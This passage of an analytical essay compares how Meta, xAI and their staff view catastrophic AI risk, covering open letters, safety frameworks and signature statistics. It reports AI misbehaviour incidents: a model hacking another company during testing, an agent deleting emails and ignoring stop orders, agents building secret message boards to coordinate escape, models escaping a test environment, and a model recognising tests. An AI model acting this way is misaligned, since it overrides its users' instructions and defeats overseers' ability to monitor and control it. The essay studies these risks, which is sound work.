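Six weeks before that post, Meta confirmed that one of its models had hacked another company during a cybersecurity test. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) traced the incident to a configuration error. No customer had chosen the model or could have punished Meta by leaving. US Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester wrote to Meta that misconfigurations were unacceptable with stakes this high. Her letter (Office of Senator Blunt Rochester, 2026) asked for federal rules on testing, containment and disclosure before "a more consequential incident".

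Liability is meant to cover such cases, and for a hack it probably can. It works much less well for a catastrophe, because a company can't pay more than it is worth. If a company worth W has a chance p of causing damage D, the most it can expect to pay is:

expected payout = p × min(D, W)

A company worth $2 trillion that caused $50 trillion of damage would pay at most 4% of it, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it only a small part of the incentive it should have to prevent that damage. If the harm is human extinction, nobody is left to sue. A court also has to trace the harm to its source, which could be very hard if someone designed a pathogen with a freely downloadable model on a private computer.

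Meta's history complicates the argument. In August it agreed to pay about $18 billion to settle claims by dozens of states that it had misled consumers about the harm its platforms could do to children. *Meta chief pushes back on AI slowdown calls* (Kitson, 2026) mentions the settlement alongside Zuckerberg's appeal to liability. A settlement doesn't prove the claims, and the size of this one suggests that liability can be expensive. But it came years after the alleged harm began. Enormous numbers of people used Facebook and Instagram throughout, so if the states were right, people will keep using a product that works against their interests.

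### AI that obeys until it doesn't

Customers can reward only the behaviour they see. An AI system that would later take a "treacherous turn" would sell as well as an aligned one, so its developers would get no warning from the market.

Zuckerberg wrote in his August essay that if billions of people were using and scrutinizing personal agents, companies would have solved alignment to those people's interests. That many users would certainly find a lot of faults, but they would be watching the agents in ordinary conditions, and the fear is about conditions that haven't arisen yet.

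Apollo Research, a company that looks for deceptive behaviour in AI models, tested Muse Spark, which Meta released in April. According to Social9's *Meta Launches Muse Spark*, Apollo found that the model often recognized test scenarios as traps. Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how a model will behave elsewhere if the model can tell it is being tested, though the finding doesn't mean that Muse Spark has bad intentions.

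Summer Yue, Meta's director of alignment and risk, encountered a small version of the problem in February 2026. Yue had told an AI agent called OpenClaw to ask before deleting any emails, and it had done so reliably on a practice inbox. When Yue gave it access to the real inbox, which was far larger, the agent lost track of the instruction, began deleting messages and ignored orders to stop. It failed because it had never faced those conditions before, not because it had a hidden goal.

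An incident last summer also gave reason to doubt that agents will restrain one another. Platformer describes how OpenAI's agents set up secret message boards in July to coordinate their escape, and rebuilt them after the company deleted the first ones. Those agents were on the same side, so agents with different owners might behave differently. But billions of personal agents would probably run on a handful of models, and a fault in one model would appear in all the agents running on it at once.

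The claim that each company can simply take the time it needs is hard to reconcile with Zuckerberg's earlier statements. In August he wrote that even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable", and that a company which doesn't put substantial computing power into self-improvement "will inherently fall behind". If both are true, a company that slows down alone puts itself at a serious disadvantage, which is why Amodei wants an agreement.

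### The researchers who disagree

Several of Zuckerberg's senior researchers had signed *Pacing the Frontier* by the day his op-ed appeared, including Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta's AI division. In a comment preserved in akrolsmir's copy, Zhao wrote that AI companies were very close to building AI that surpasses the best people on almost every measure of intelligence, and that this would bring "unprecedented social and safety risks".

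Dawn Song, a vice president of AI research and a specialist in computer security, was more cautious about pacing. Song called it "heavy-handed and potentially extreme", said it might never be necessary, and warned that a badly designed version could do more harm than good. But Song, who had helped measure how well AI agents find and exploit real software flaws, thought the tools for pacing had to exist before a crisis and be international, since one company or country can't set the pace while all the others are racing. In September, Zuckerberg claimed almost the opposite.

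Michael Tontchev, who leads the platform Meta uses for safety evaluations, sounds as worried as the most worried people at Anthropic. He expects superhuman AI within three to ten years and thinks the safeguards that might keep it under human control are "not on track to be ready". He compared facing a superintelligence to playing chess against it: "You will just lose." Jason Bohrer, a safety researcher, saw great benefits in AI but wrote that the risks of cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control "are real", and that safety could keep up only through international coordination. Yue signed without commenting.

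Other Meta signers held a wide range of views. Prakash Murugesan, a research engineer, thought the risks of recursive self-improvement had already arrived and that no private company should set the guardrails. Nate Kratzer, a data scientist, believed good outcomes were the most likely but took the chance of a catastrophic one seriously. One anonymous employee thought people had exaggerated the hacking abilities of frontier models, but feared that ordinary models could attack hospitals around the clock. Like the signers at other companies, Meta's signers are self-selected, and they are few for a company of its size. Some people at Meta are alarmed, including near the top of its research staff, but we can't tell from the signers how common that alarm is.

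At least one executive also takes some catastrophic risks seriously. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, signed a June 2026 letter on bioweapons. A few months before joining Meta in 2025, he co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, which treats loss of control as a national security threat.

### Does "open dismissal" still fit?

The view that loss of control is nonsense fits LeCun, and it fitted much of Meta's leadership until about 2024. The company's official documents now treat loss of control as a risk worth testing for. In April 2026 Meta announced a revised safety framework with a new section on the subject. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* now lists loss of control as one of three areas of catastrophic risk, along with cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Yue publicized the first assessment under the new framework, according to PulseAugur. In that assessment, the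 *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, Meta judged the remaining risk acceptable. In July, Meta (2026) rated loss of control "moderate or lower" for an updated version of the model, which had reached "high risk" in at least one other area before the company added safeguards.

Zuckerberg's position is harder to classify. He still complains that AI developers' talk is "filled with doom", and in the NBC interview he said developers should concentrate on agents that understand what users want, not on catastrophic scenarios. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, thinks Zuckerberg is plainly underestimating the danger. Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, quote Aguirre asking why Meta thinks anyone could control something "exponentially smarter, faster, and more capable". But Zuckerberg no longer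 denies that people could lose control of AI. He thinks competition will prevent this, and he has not said how likely competition is to fail.

So "dismissal" now accurately describes only some of Meta's leaders, mostly former ones, and only their views on loss of control. Zuckerberg disagrees with Amodei mainly about the remedy, and he has real influence over that. *Mark Zuckerberg's race to the bottom* (Yank-Jacobs, 2026) reports that he wrote the safety statement that AI chief executives signed at the White House in September, and calls the statement toothless. He also holds a majority of Meta's shareholder votes, so Zhao or Song would have to persuade him if they wanted the company to join a slowdown.

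## What do Elon Musk and xAI's safety staff believe?

Elon Musk warned the public about AI before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, and his estimates of the risk are about as high as Geoffrey Hinton's. But xAI itself has said little about extreme risks, and several people who led its safety work had left by February 2026.

### Musk's warnings and estimates

In October 2014 Musk told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that AI was probably humanity's "biggest existential threat", and called for regulatory oversight. In the same talk he said "with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon", which Afifi-Sabet (2026) uses as a title. At a dinner that year, Mark Zuckerberg and his researchers tried to talk Musk out of these fears. Musk answered that AI was improving so quickly that it could become dangerous before anyone realized. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius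 Makers*, quoted by the journalist Garrison Lovely, nobody at the dinner could quite tell whether Musk meant it or was posturing. Musk probably did mean it, since he has repeated the warning for twelve years.

In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a pause in the training of the most powerful models. He also told Tesla's investors that AI "stresses me out" and that he feared he had done some things to accelerate it, according to Fortune (2023). His best-known estimates came over the next two years:

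- In September 2023 he told US senators there was "some chance – above zero – that AI will kill us all", as the Future of Life Institute records.
- In March 2024 he said he probably agreed with Hinton that the chance of AI ending humanity was about 10% or 20%.
- In October 2024 he told a conference in Riyadh that AI was "most likely going to be great", but that there was a chance "that could be 10% to 20%, that it goes bad". Fortune (2024) noted that xAI was reportedly raising money at the time.
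- In February 2025 he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that the chance of annihilation was only 20%.

These estimates are nearly the same number, but they don't all describe the same event, since "goes bad" could cover much more than the death of everyone. None of them has a time frame.

Musk's views on human control make his estimates even harder to compare with other people's. In February 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI might exceed the sum of human intelligence in five or six years, and that he didn't think humans would control something vastly more intelligent than themselves. Most safety researchers would call a permanent loss of control a catastrophe. Musk seems to regard it as the normal course of events and to think it could still turn out well. If he counted it as a catastrophe, his estimate would have been far above 20%, unless he has become much more pessimistic about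 human control since he gave it.

### Who should check the companies?

In July 2026 Musk publicly endorsed Demis Hassabis's proposal for governing frontier models, according to Benzinga's *Elon Musk Just Agreed With Google*. *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he also had his own plan, in which leading companies would give one another a week or two of early access to new models. The government would step in only if a company ignored a problem a rival had found, because Musk doubted officials understood the technology well enough to judge a release.

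Rivals have the expertise to find faults and a motive to look hard for them. They also have a motive to exaggerate the faults they find, or to go easy on each other in the hope of being treated the same way. The Hugging Face hack happened during internal testing, so the plan would have missed it. OpenAI disclosed that hack the day after Musk recorded the interview. xAI didn't belong to the Frontier Model Forum, through which six large companies already share information about threats.

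By September Musk was willing to go further. Within hours of Dario Amodei's essay on pacing, he backed the proposal to place independent evaluators inside AI companies and said he would meet his rivals to discuss it, according to *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* (Ough, 2026). Two days later he said on a podcast that the danger was "very significant at this point". His reason, quoted in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?* (Legum, 2026), was that when many people from Anthropic and OpenAI call their own models very dangerous, "we should believe them".

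This is a sensible reason, but it relies on what staff at Musk's competitors have seen. A slowdown would also harm xAI less than it would harm them. Futurism's *Safety Last* reports that one former employee described xAI as "stuck in the catch-up phase".

### Why build it anyway?

Musk launched xAI a few months after signing the letter that called for a pause. He said a pause didn't "seem realistic", so he might as well try to win, according to Puck's *Hey Grok, Is Elon Giving Up on A.I.?* (2026). He wanted to offer a "third option" besides OpenAI and Google, whose products he thought too "woke".

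Anthropic's staff have defended their company in a similar way. Besides the claim that the race will go on regardless, the argument has two premises. The new company has to be safer than the ones it might beat, and it must not make the race much more dangerous by joining. Let s be the chance that the new company builds the decisive system, x the risk of catastrophe if it does, r the risk from its rivals' systems, and d the amount that the extra competition adds to r. The total risk is then:

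risk = s × x + (1 − s) × (r + d)

Suppose rivals' systems carry a 20% risk of catastrophe, xAI's would carry 10%, and xAI has a one-in-five chance of building advanced AI first. If the extra competition adds no risk, xAI's entry lowers the total from 20% to 18%. But if competition raises the risk from rivals' systems by more than 2.5 percentage points, the world would have been safer without xAI. These made-up numbers illustrate why a company with a modest chance of winning has to be much safer than its rivals to justify joining the race.

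Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015, partly as a counterweight to Google, and is now one of OpenAI's harshest critics. If his first attempt at a careful competitor became part of the problem, he needs some reason to expect xAI to do better.

### Would a curious AI keep us?

Musk's reason is that xAI is trying to build an AI with better values. Since he doesn't expect people to stay in control, almost everything depends on what the AI wants. He has said that he wants it to be "maximally truth-seeking", and its purpose is to understand the universe. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, quotes Musk's case at length. It goes roughly like this:

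1. An AI that wants to understand the universe must care about truth, because a deluded mind can't discover new physics.
2. Understanding requires intelligence and probably consciousness, so the AI will want to spread both.
3. Humanity is part of the universe, and a more interesting part than rocks or a lot of identical robots.
4. A curious AI will therefore want to see where humanity goes.
5. So it has a reason to keep people alive and help their civilization expand.

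The first step has some merit, since an AI with badly mistaken beliefs could do harm. In a podcast covered by Newsio's *Elon Musk lists his three most important ingredients for AI* (2025), Musk warned that forcing an AI to believe falsehoods could lead it to bad conclusions. But a system that seeks the truth, and even understands the world perfectly, could still lie to the people trying to supervise it.

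The last two steps are weak because being curious about something doesn't imply caring about it. Biologists are curious about mice, but they breed, infect and dissect them. Musk himself pointed out in a 2018 interview, Axios' *Elon Musk: Humans must merge with machines*, that when humans became much smarter than other primates, they pushed those primates into very small habitats. People find gorillas fascinating, but there are still very few gorillas. An AI that was curious about humans might keep a few thousand of them and use the rest of the planet for something else.

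Mowshowitz adds that humans would have to be more interesting to a powerful AI than everything else it could do with the same matter and energy, not just more interesting than rocks. If identical robots are dull, the AI could make them different from one another. It could also make people more interesting by altering them in ways they might not like. And if it only wants to know what becomes of humanity, ending humanity would be the easiest way to find out.

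Musk could reply that he wants to give the AI more than curiosity. He told Patel that he would emphasize to Grok that it should expand human consciousness, and he praised Anthropic's interpretability work as a way to find out why a model goes wrong. But if the AI needs a separate concern for people, that concern protects them rather than its truth-seeking, and xAI has the same alignment problem as other AI companies.

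### The risk framework

xAI has changed its safety framework several times. In February 2025 it published a draft, xAI's first *Risk Management Framework* (2025), which applied only to future models not yet in development, and promised an update within three months. The full version, xAI's *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025, took six. The company revised it that December and again in June 2026.

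| | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Harms | Malicious use; loss of control | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation |
| Limit on answering restricted biology and chemistry questions | Under 1 in 20 | No number |
| Limit on dishonesty | Under 1 in 2 on a test called MASK | No number |
| Named tests of dangerous knowledge and skills | Four, on virology, laboratory work, cyberattacks and weapons-related knowledge | None |

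MASK compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer when a prompt pressures it to lie. Under the limit in xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* of December 2025, the company could release a model that lied in 49% of these tests. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* (2025), a critique of the August version, argued that MASK has "almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment." A model can lie under pressure without having a dangerous goal, and a model that has one might behave well if it recognized the test. xAI also applied the limit inconsistently. According to the same critique, the company dismissed a coding model's MASK results on the grounds that few people would use the model as a general assistant. The framework made no such exception, and a coding agent that works with little supervision is one of the likelier systems to get out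 of control.

The latest version, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), is broader. xAI now commits to assessing its frontier models fully at least once a year, and may run smaller evaluations after events such as a serious incident or a model update. It also says it will continue developing, selling or using a model only if the risks are acceptable. This is an improvement on paper, because METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) had found that xAI's framework, unlike those of eight other companies, set no conditions for halting development. But xAI decides for itself which risks are acceptable, and because it publishes no limits, outsiders can't tell whether it has kept this commitment. The old limits were weak, so their removal matters less than xAI's failure to replace them. The new list of harms follows the European Union's code of practice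 for AI companies, so it may reflect regulation more than a change in xAI's views. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave the company a failing grade.

xAI's assessment of cyberattacks did become more serious. In December it reported that its models remained below the offensive abilities of a human professional. By June it wrote that frontier models could already give attackers "meaningful uplift".

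xAI defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. To address this risk, the company says it trains models against deception and flattery, tests agents in closed environments and monitors models after release. It still calls the exact scenarios "speculative", and gives the example of a superintelligent system that "hypothetically might escape the control of its developers". Three weeks after this version took effect, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment. Those models weren't superintelligent, but the disclosure made the word "hypothetically" look dated. The word also fits poorly with Musk's belief that people won't be able to control superintelligence at all.

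### The people who worked on safety

Some of xAI's early staff took the risk of extinction from AI seriously. Two of the twelve founders, Igor Babuschkin and Tony Wu, signed the one-sentence statement on extinction risk in 2023. Babuschkin left in August 2025 to start an investment firm that backs safety research. Wu left in February 2026, a day before Jimmy Ba, the cofounder who led research and safety. Fortune (2026) reported that half the founders had left by then. In a farewell post, Ba thanked Musk and predicted that recursive self-improvement would probably begin within a year.

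Dan Hendrycks, an outside adviser, was the most worried person connected with xAI's safety work. He directs the Center for AI Safety and organized the 2023 statement. He began advising xAI when it launched, and that year he put his p(doom) above 80%. He had some influence on the earlier frameworks, or at least on what they measured, because he helped create MASK and several other tests listed in them.

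Norman Mu, who led a safety team at xAI, and Vincent Stark, the head of product safety, left around the same time as Wu and Ba. Unlike Jacob Coxon, Mu thanked the company in his farewell. He also listed what his team had done, including the first full framework and the first reports on xAI's models. The team was probably small, since these few departures were enough for a former employee to call safety "a dead org at xAI" in The Verge's *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?* (2026). This person said that the company had let the safety team go and that little review of its models remained. Another former employee said that Musk regarded safety measures as censorship and pushed for a less restricted model, according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. Both sources were anonymous, and as former employees they may have had grievances.

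Musk didn't really deny that the team was gone. According to Mowshowitz, he replied that safety teams have no power and exist to reassure outsiders, and that at xAI "everyone's job is safety". Musk has a point about power, since OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team within a year of creating it. But testing whether a model could help someone make a pathogen takes specialists, and somebody needs the authority to delay a release when the result is bad. It is unclear who would have that authority if everyone is responsible for safety.

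The trouble may have started earlier, according to a lawsuit by Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer. Kim alleges that he repeatedly complained that the company was neglecting safety while developing Grok, and that it fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present his concerns to its leaders. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reported the claims, which have not yet been tested in court.

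Researchers at rival companies had also complained in public. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a report on its safety testing, Samuel Marks of Anthropic called this reckless, and Boaz Barak of OpenAI called the company's handling of safety completely irresponsible. Hendrycks replied that xAI had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but the company hadn't published the results. Neither Marks nor Barak routinely attacks competitors, and Barak is fairly relaxed about catastrophic risk by the standards of the field.

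xAI's remaining staff have been quiet, and none of them appears to have signed the July 2026 statement on pacing. They may not be worried, or they may have noticed what Kim says happened to him.

A leader's high estimate of the risk doesn't predict a large or outspoken safety team. Hassabis won't give a number, but the lab he co-founded has a large safety group with a published plan. Musk's estimate is about as high as Hinton's, but he doesn't expect human control to last, distrusts safety departments, and puts his hopes in the AI's own character. Someone with those beliefs has little reason to hire many people to monitor and restrain AI, even if he is very worried about it.

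## How do staff and leaders respond to the same statement?

Interviews and essays are hard to compare because every speaker chooses the subject and the wording. People deciding whether to sign an open letter all respond to the same text, and four letters since 2023 allow this comparison across the five companies. The letters call for very different things, though, and what a letter calls for seems to affect the number of signers even more than where people work does.

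### Extinction and superintelligence

The first statement, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, came out in May 2023. Its single sentence says that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg signed it, as did Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and two of xAI's founders. TIME noted at the time that nobody from Meta had signed.

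Musk isn't among the prominent signers of the extinction statement either, although he had signed the March letter calling for a pause. According to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, he was the only leader of an AI company to back the pause, and the extinction statement called for no restrictions. So in 2023 the other chief executives signed a warning about extinction but not a call to limit their own work.

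The best-known signers on the center's page include seven people from Google and DeepMind, five from OpenAI, and two each from Anthropic and xAI. The organizers published only names they considered prominent enough, so these numbers mostly reflect how many well-known people each company employed and don't indicate how many of its staff agreed.

The October 2025 statement on superintelligence asked for much more. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reports that the signers wanted to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Almost 65,000 people had signed by the end of October, including the conservative commentator Steve Bannon and Apple's cofounder Steve Wozniak.

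Very few of the signers worked at a frontier company. The Future of Life Institute, which organized the statement, later counted six current employees of Anthropic, five of Google DeepMind, four of OpenAI, and none of Meta or xAI. No senior executive at any of these five companies had signed. Of the eight companies the institute checked, only the Chinese developer z.AI had a chief executive who signed. The institute had mentioned signers from Meta in its October newsletter, but they may have left the company by the time of the later count.

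These numbers are too small to rank the companies. If one more person at OpenAI and one fewer at Anthropic had signed, all three companies would have had five signatories. The numbers do show how unpopular the request was among staff, including people who think the danger is grave. That isn't surprising, since employees who signed were asking governments to forbid what their employer was trying to build.

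### The letter on synthetic DNA

In June 2026 the heads of rival companies backed a much narrower proposal, in a letter asking legislators to make the screening of synthetic DNA orders mandatory. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, helped to organize the letter. DNA suppliers would have to check each order for dangerous sequences, verify the customer and keep records, so that investigators could trace a pathogen back to its source. Many of the largest suppliers already do this voluntarily.

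FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) cites AI as the reason to act quickly. AI systems now outperform expert virologists on questions about laboratory procedures in the experts' own fields. The letter calls the evidence about the present danger "genuinely mixed", but the signers thought that a lack of knowledge, which has kept most bad actors from making biological weapons, might soon stop being a barrier.

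Hassabis, Altman, Amodei and Meta's Alexandr Wang signed the statement, but Zuckerberg and Musk did not. The list has three people from OpenAI (and two more from its foundation), two from Google, one each from Anthropic and Meta, and nobody from xAI. The organizers wanted prominent names, so Anthropic's single signature doesn't mean its staff care less about pathogens than OpenAI's do.

Axios privately asks nearly every AI leader which risk worries them most, and reports that almost all name a killer pathogen. It also cites a study in which 272 researchers assessed the main risks from AI and estimated a 12% chance of a catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons and similar capabilities by 2030. The study defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage.

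But the letter is weak evidence of how the companies differ. According to its text, support for screening "does not depend on any particular view of AI", and one signer was Sayash Kapoor, a coauthor of *AI Snake Oil* and a well-known skeptic of claims about superintelligence. The new duties would fall on DNA suppliers, not on AI companies. The letter also concerns misuse, which even Zuckerberg has long accepted as a sensible worry, so a chief executive who thinks loss of control is a fantasy could readily sign it.

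### *Pacing the Frontier*

The July 2026 letter is the best of the four for comparing companies, because more than a thousand employees signed it and the list of signatories includes their employers. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, organized it, according to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*.

*Pacing the Frontier* says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. It warns of "a real risk" that AI will then improve faster than people can understand or control it, so society may need a way to buy time. It also says that no company or country wants to slow down alone, and that nobody yet has the tools to coordinate a slowdown. The signers therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

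The signers asked for a way to slow AI development, but left open when it should be used. Some of the first reports didn't make this clear. 6abc's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a copy of a CNN story, opens by saying that staff had urged the government to slow AI down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan that they didn't want a pause.

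On July 28, the day of publication, akrolsmir saved a list of 1,134 signers. Of these, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google, 62 at Meta and none at xAI. The other 18 worked at smaller developers, such as Thinking Machines, or at large companies outside these five, such as Microsoft. Willison (2026) recorded in *Open letters about AI development* that the total had reached 1,324 by August 2.

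Amodei was the only one of the five companies' best-known leaders on the July 28 list:

| | Extinction, May 2023 | Superintelligence ban, October 2025 | DNA screening, June 2026 | Pacing, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Signed | No | Signed | Signed |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Signed | No | Signed | No, but the company endorsed it |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Signed | No | Signed | No |
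| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | No | No | No, but Alexandr Wang signed | No |
| Elon Musk, xAI | No | No | No | No |

Support was broader just below the chief executives. Four more of Anthropic's cofounders signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist and its chief research officer, Mark Chen. Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, was on the first list, and Legg signed within two days. At Google and Meta, some very senior people supported a request that their chief executives hadn't signed.

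### Is Anthropic's staff five times as worried as Google's?

The raw totals favor large companies, so the AI researcher Andrew Trask divided them by the number of people who gave each company as their employer on LinkedIn. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, reproduces the figures, which date from the evening of July 28:

| | Signature rate | Signers | LinkedIn headcount |
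|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |

The ratio of 9.8% to 1.9% is about five. Trask counted signers by searching the letter's web page for each company's name, which could pick up a few stray mentions, but his counts are close to akrolsmir's. The larger problems are the denominators he used and what a signature means.

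**Google is bigger than DeepMind.** The list mostly gives the employer as just "Google", and Trask compared all the signers from Google with the headcount of DeepMind alone. At least some of them work elsewhere in Google, including a security chief at Google Cloud. If a quarter of the 199 work outside DeepMind, the share of DeepMind staff who signed is about 1.5%, and the gap with Anthropic is nearly sevenfold.

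**LinkedIn headcounts are unreliable.** People forget to update their profiles when they leave, and contractors may list a company that doesn't formally employ them. Trask's figure for Anthropic is close to the 5,300 employees in its prospectus, but his figure for OpenAI is more than twice the roughly 4,500 usually reported. With 4,500 employees, OpenAI's rate would be 7.8%, not far below Anthropic's. OpenAI was hiring quickly in 2026 and the 4,500 may be out of date, so the true rate is probably between 3.3% and 7.8%. The apparent threefold gap between Anthropic and OpenAI could therefore be mostly a counting error.

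The headcount used for DeepMind may also be too high. If DeepMind employs 6,000 people and three quarters of the Google signers work there, its rate is 2.5% and the gap with Anthropic is about fourfold. The original ratio of five may still be close, partly because the two errors work in opposite directions.

**Not everyone had the same chance to sign.** Nobody can sign a letter they haven't heard of. The signature rate is really a product:

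signature rate = share of staff who saw the letter in time × share of those who signed

Staff at Anthropic and DeepMind could hold the same opinions and still show the whole fivefold gap in signing rates if a larger share of Anthropic's staff saw the letter before it came out. For example, if half of Anthropic's staff and a tenth of DeepMind's saw it, and one in five of those at each company signed, the rates would be 10% and 2%.

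The organizers haven't published how many people they approached, and Mowshowitz thinks they concentrated on senior staff. Safety researchers also tend to know one another, so a letter that spreads through friends will reach more people at a company with many safety researchers. But the letter was in the news all week, and by August 2 most people at these companies had probably heard of it, yet the list had grown by only about a sixth. If many potential signers hadn't heard of the letter at first, the list would probably have grown more, although verifying where new signers worked may have delayed adding some of them.

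**Signing was easier at some companies.** Anthropic employees who signed were agreeing with their chief executive. Mowshowitz quotes statements from Anthropic and OpenAI that endorsed the letter after it was published. When CNN asked for comment, Meta declined and Google didn't immediately respond. An equally worried employee at Google or Meta therefore had more reason to hesitate.

The list has some evidence for this. More than a third of Google's signers withheld their names, compared with just under a quarter of Anthropic's and fewer than a fifth of OpenAI's. Most of Meta's signers gave their names, even though Zuckerberg publicly took the other side. But perhaps only the boldest people at Meta signed at all.

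Caution alone doesn't easily explain Google's low signing rate in July, because hundreds of its employees had challenged their own leadership in February 2026. That month, employees of Google and OpenAI urged both companies to refuse the Pentagon's demands to use their models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing people without human oversight. Engadget reported more than 450 signatures, almost 400 of them from Google and the rest from OpenAI. In July, OpenAI had far more signers than Google. Google is much larger than OpenAI, and its staff have a history of protesting against military work, so the February letter may have particularly appealed to them.

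**People signed the letter for different reasons.** Mowshowitz explains that it avoids the word "pause", distinguishes preparing to act from acting, and doesn't spell out the danger of extinction. Anyone who thought the ability to slow down might someday be useful could sign. That attracted more signers but made each signature less informative about the signer's views. One OpenAI signer, Dylan Moore, wrote that the United States should avoid slowing down while its competitors keep advancing. Mowshowitz concluded that many employees of the major companies were "terrified" of what might happen next. Some clearly were, judging from their comments, but several signers were not.

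Staff at every company saw the same loose wording, so it doesn't explain the gap between companies. But it does make the gap a measure of support for having a brake rather than of fear of a catastrophe. Anthropic had published research in June arguing for such tools, so its employees had heard the case for them at work. Its signers also include recruiters and salespeople, who may have found that case convincing without studying the technical problem.

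Anthropic's staff probably support pacing more than Google DeepMind's staff do, but the "five times" figure measures only signatures.

### The people who didn't sign

Even at Anthropic, which endorsed the letter and whose chief executive signed it, nine out of ten employees didn't sign. They didn't necessarily oppose it. Many people never sign open letters, some were probably busy or on vacation, and others may have thought their names would add nothing.

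Neither Altman nor Hassabis is on the July 28 list of signatories, but both were closer to the letter's position than some of the people who signed. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the letter, and Hassabis had long wished for a slower pace.

People can also decline to sign the letter because they want a stronger one. Nate Soares, who heads a research institute that wants AI development to stop, thought the wording played down the danger. An employee who agreed with him might have refused to sign, and would then be counted the same way in Trask's figures as a colleague who considered the subject silly.

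The signatures show only the minimum level of support. If everyone who signed meant it, at least 9.8% of Anthropic's staff and about 1.9% of DeepMind's wanted the tools for pacing, but the true share at either company could be as high as 100%. Those ranges overlap almost completely, so finding out whether support differs would require an anonymous survey that asks a random sample of staff at each company the same question.

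### The safety leads

The comparison looks different if it includes only the people in charge of safety. At Anthropic, Jan Leike, Evan Hubinger and Ethan Perez signed. Leike previously helped lead OpenAI's Superalignment team. OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, signed too, as did Bowen Baker, who manages its research on monitoring models. Anca Dragan signed at Google and Summer Yue at Meta. No one from xAI signed, but several people who led its safety work had already left.

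The pattern also holds among staff below the top leaders. At least 12 of the 30 people who wrote Google DeepMind's 2025 plan for AGI safety were on the July 28 list as Google employees. That is at least 40%, around twenty times the rate for DeepMind as a whole. The organizers may have tried especially hard to reach well-known safety researchers, which would exaggerate the difference. Even so, a safety researcher at Google was probably much more likely to sign than an average employee of Anthropic.

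The split between leaders and staff was clearest at Meta. Zuckerberg's op-ed on superintelligence came out on the same day as the letter, and Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) lists both among that week's competing statements. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that he also told the New York Times that controlling AI tightly would mean "abandoning our values", a view at odds with the letter that his director of alignment and his chief scientist had both signed.

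The safety leads at four companies agreed with one another even though their employers had split four days earlier over a letter supporting open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Nvidia and Microsoft were promoting the letter, and Axios reports that Meta, Google and OpenAI joined them. Anthropic didn't join and published its own position.

The simplest explanation is that people's jobs affect their views. Someone who tests models' behavior every day, and knows how weak the tests are, has good reason to want more time. Safety leads also have a professional interest in a slower pace, which would give their teams more time and probably more influence. Their agreement is therefore less surprising, though they may still be right. They also don't necessarily agree about the odds of catastrophe, since Hubinger and OpenAI's Boaz Barak, who is much less worried, signed the same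 text.

Another possibility is that people who were already worried went looking for such jobs. Dragan and Dawn Song both signed the extinction statement in 2023 as professors at Berkeley. By 2026 Dragan was at Google and Song was at Meta, and both signed again. Their concern began before they joined those companies.

How much a signature can accomplish still depends on the signer's employer. Anthropic's chief executive signed along with its safety leads, whereas Yue and Zhao signed at Meta but their chief executive did not.

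## Do the companies' rules, lobbying and business interests fit their stated views?

Signing a statement about AI risk requires almost nothing of a company. Safety rules can delay a product, and lobbying uses up money and goodwill, so both are better evidence of what a company will do about the risk. On this evidence, Anthropic comes closest to acting on its leaders' stated views, and xAI falls furthest short of Musk's. But four of the five companies had promised to stop on their own if their models became too dangerous, and all four have since weakened that promise.

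### Grades for safety

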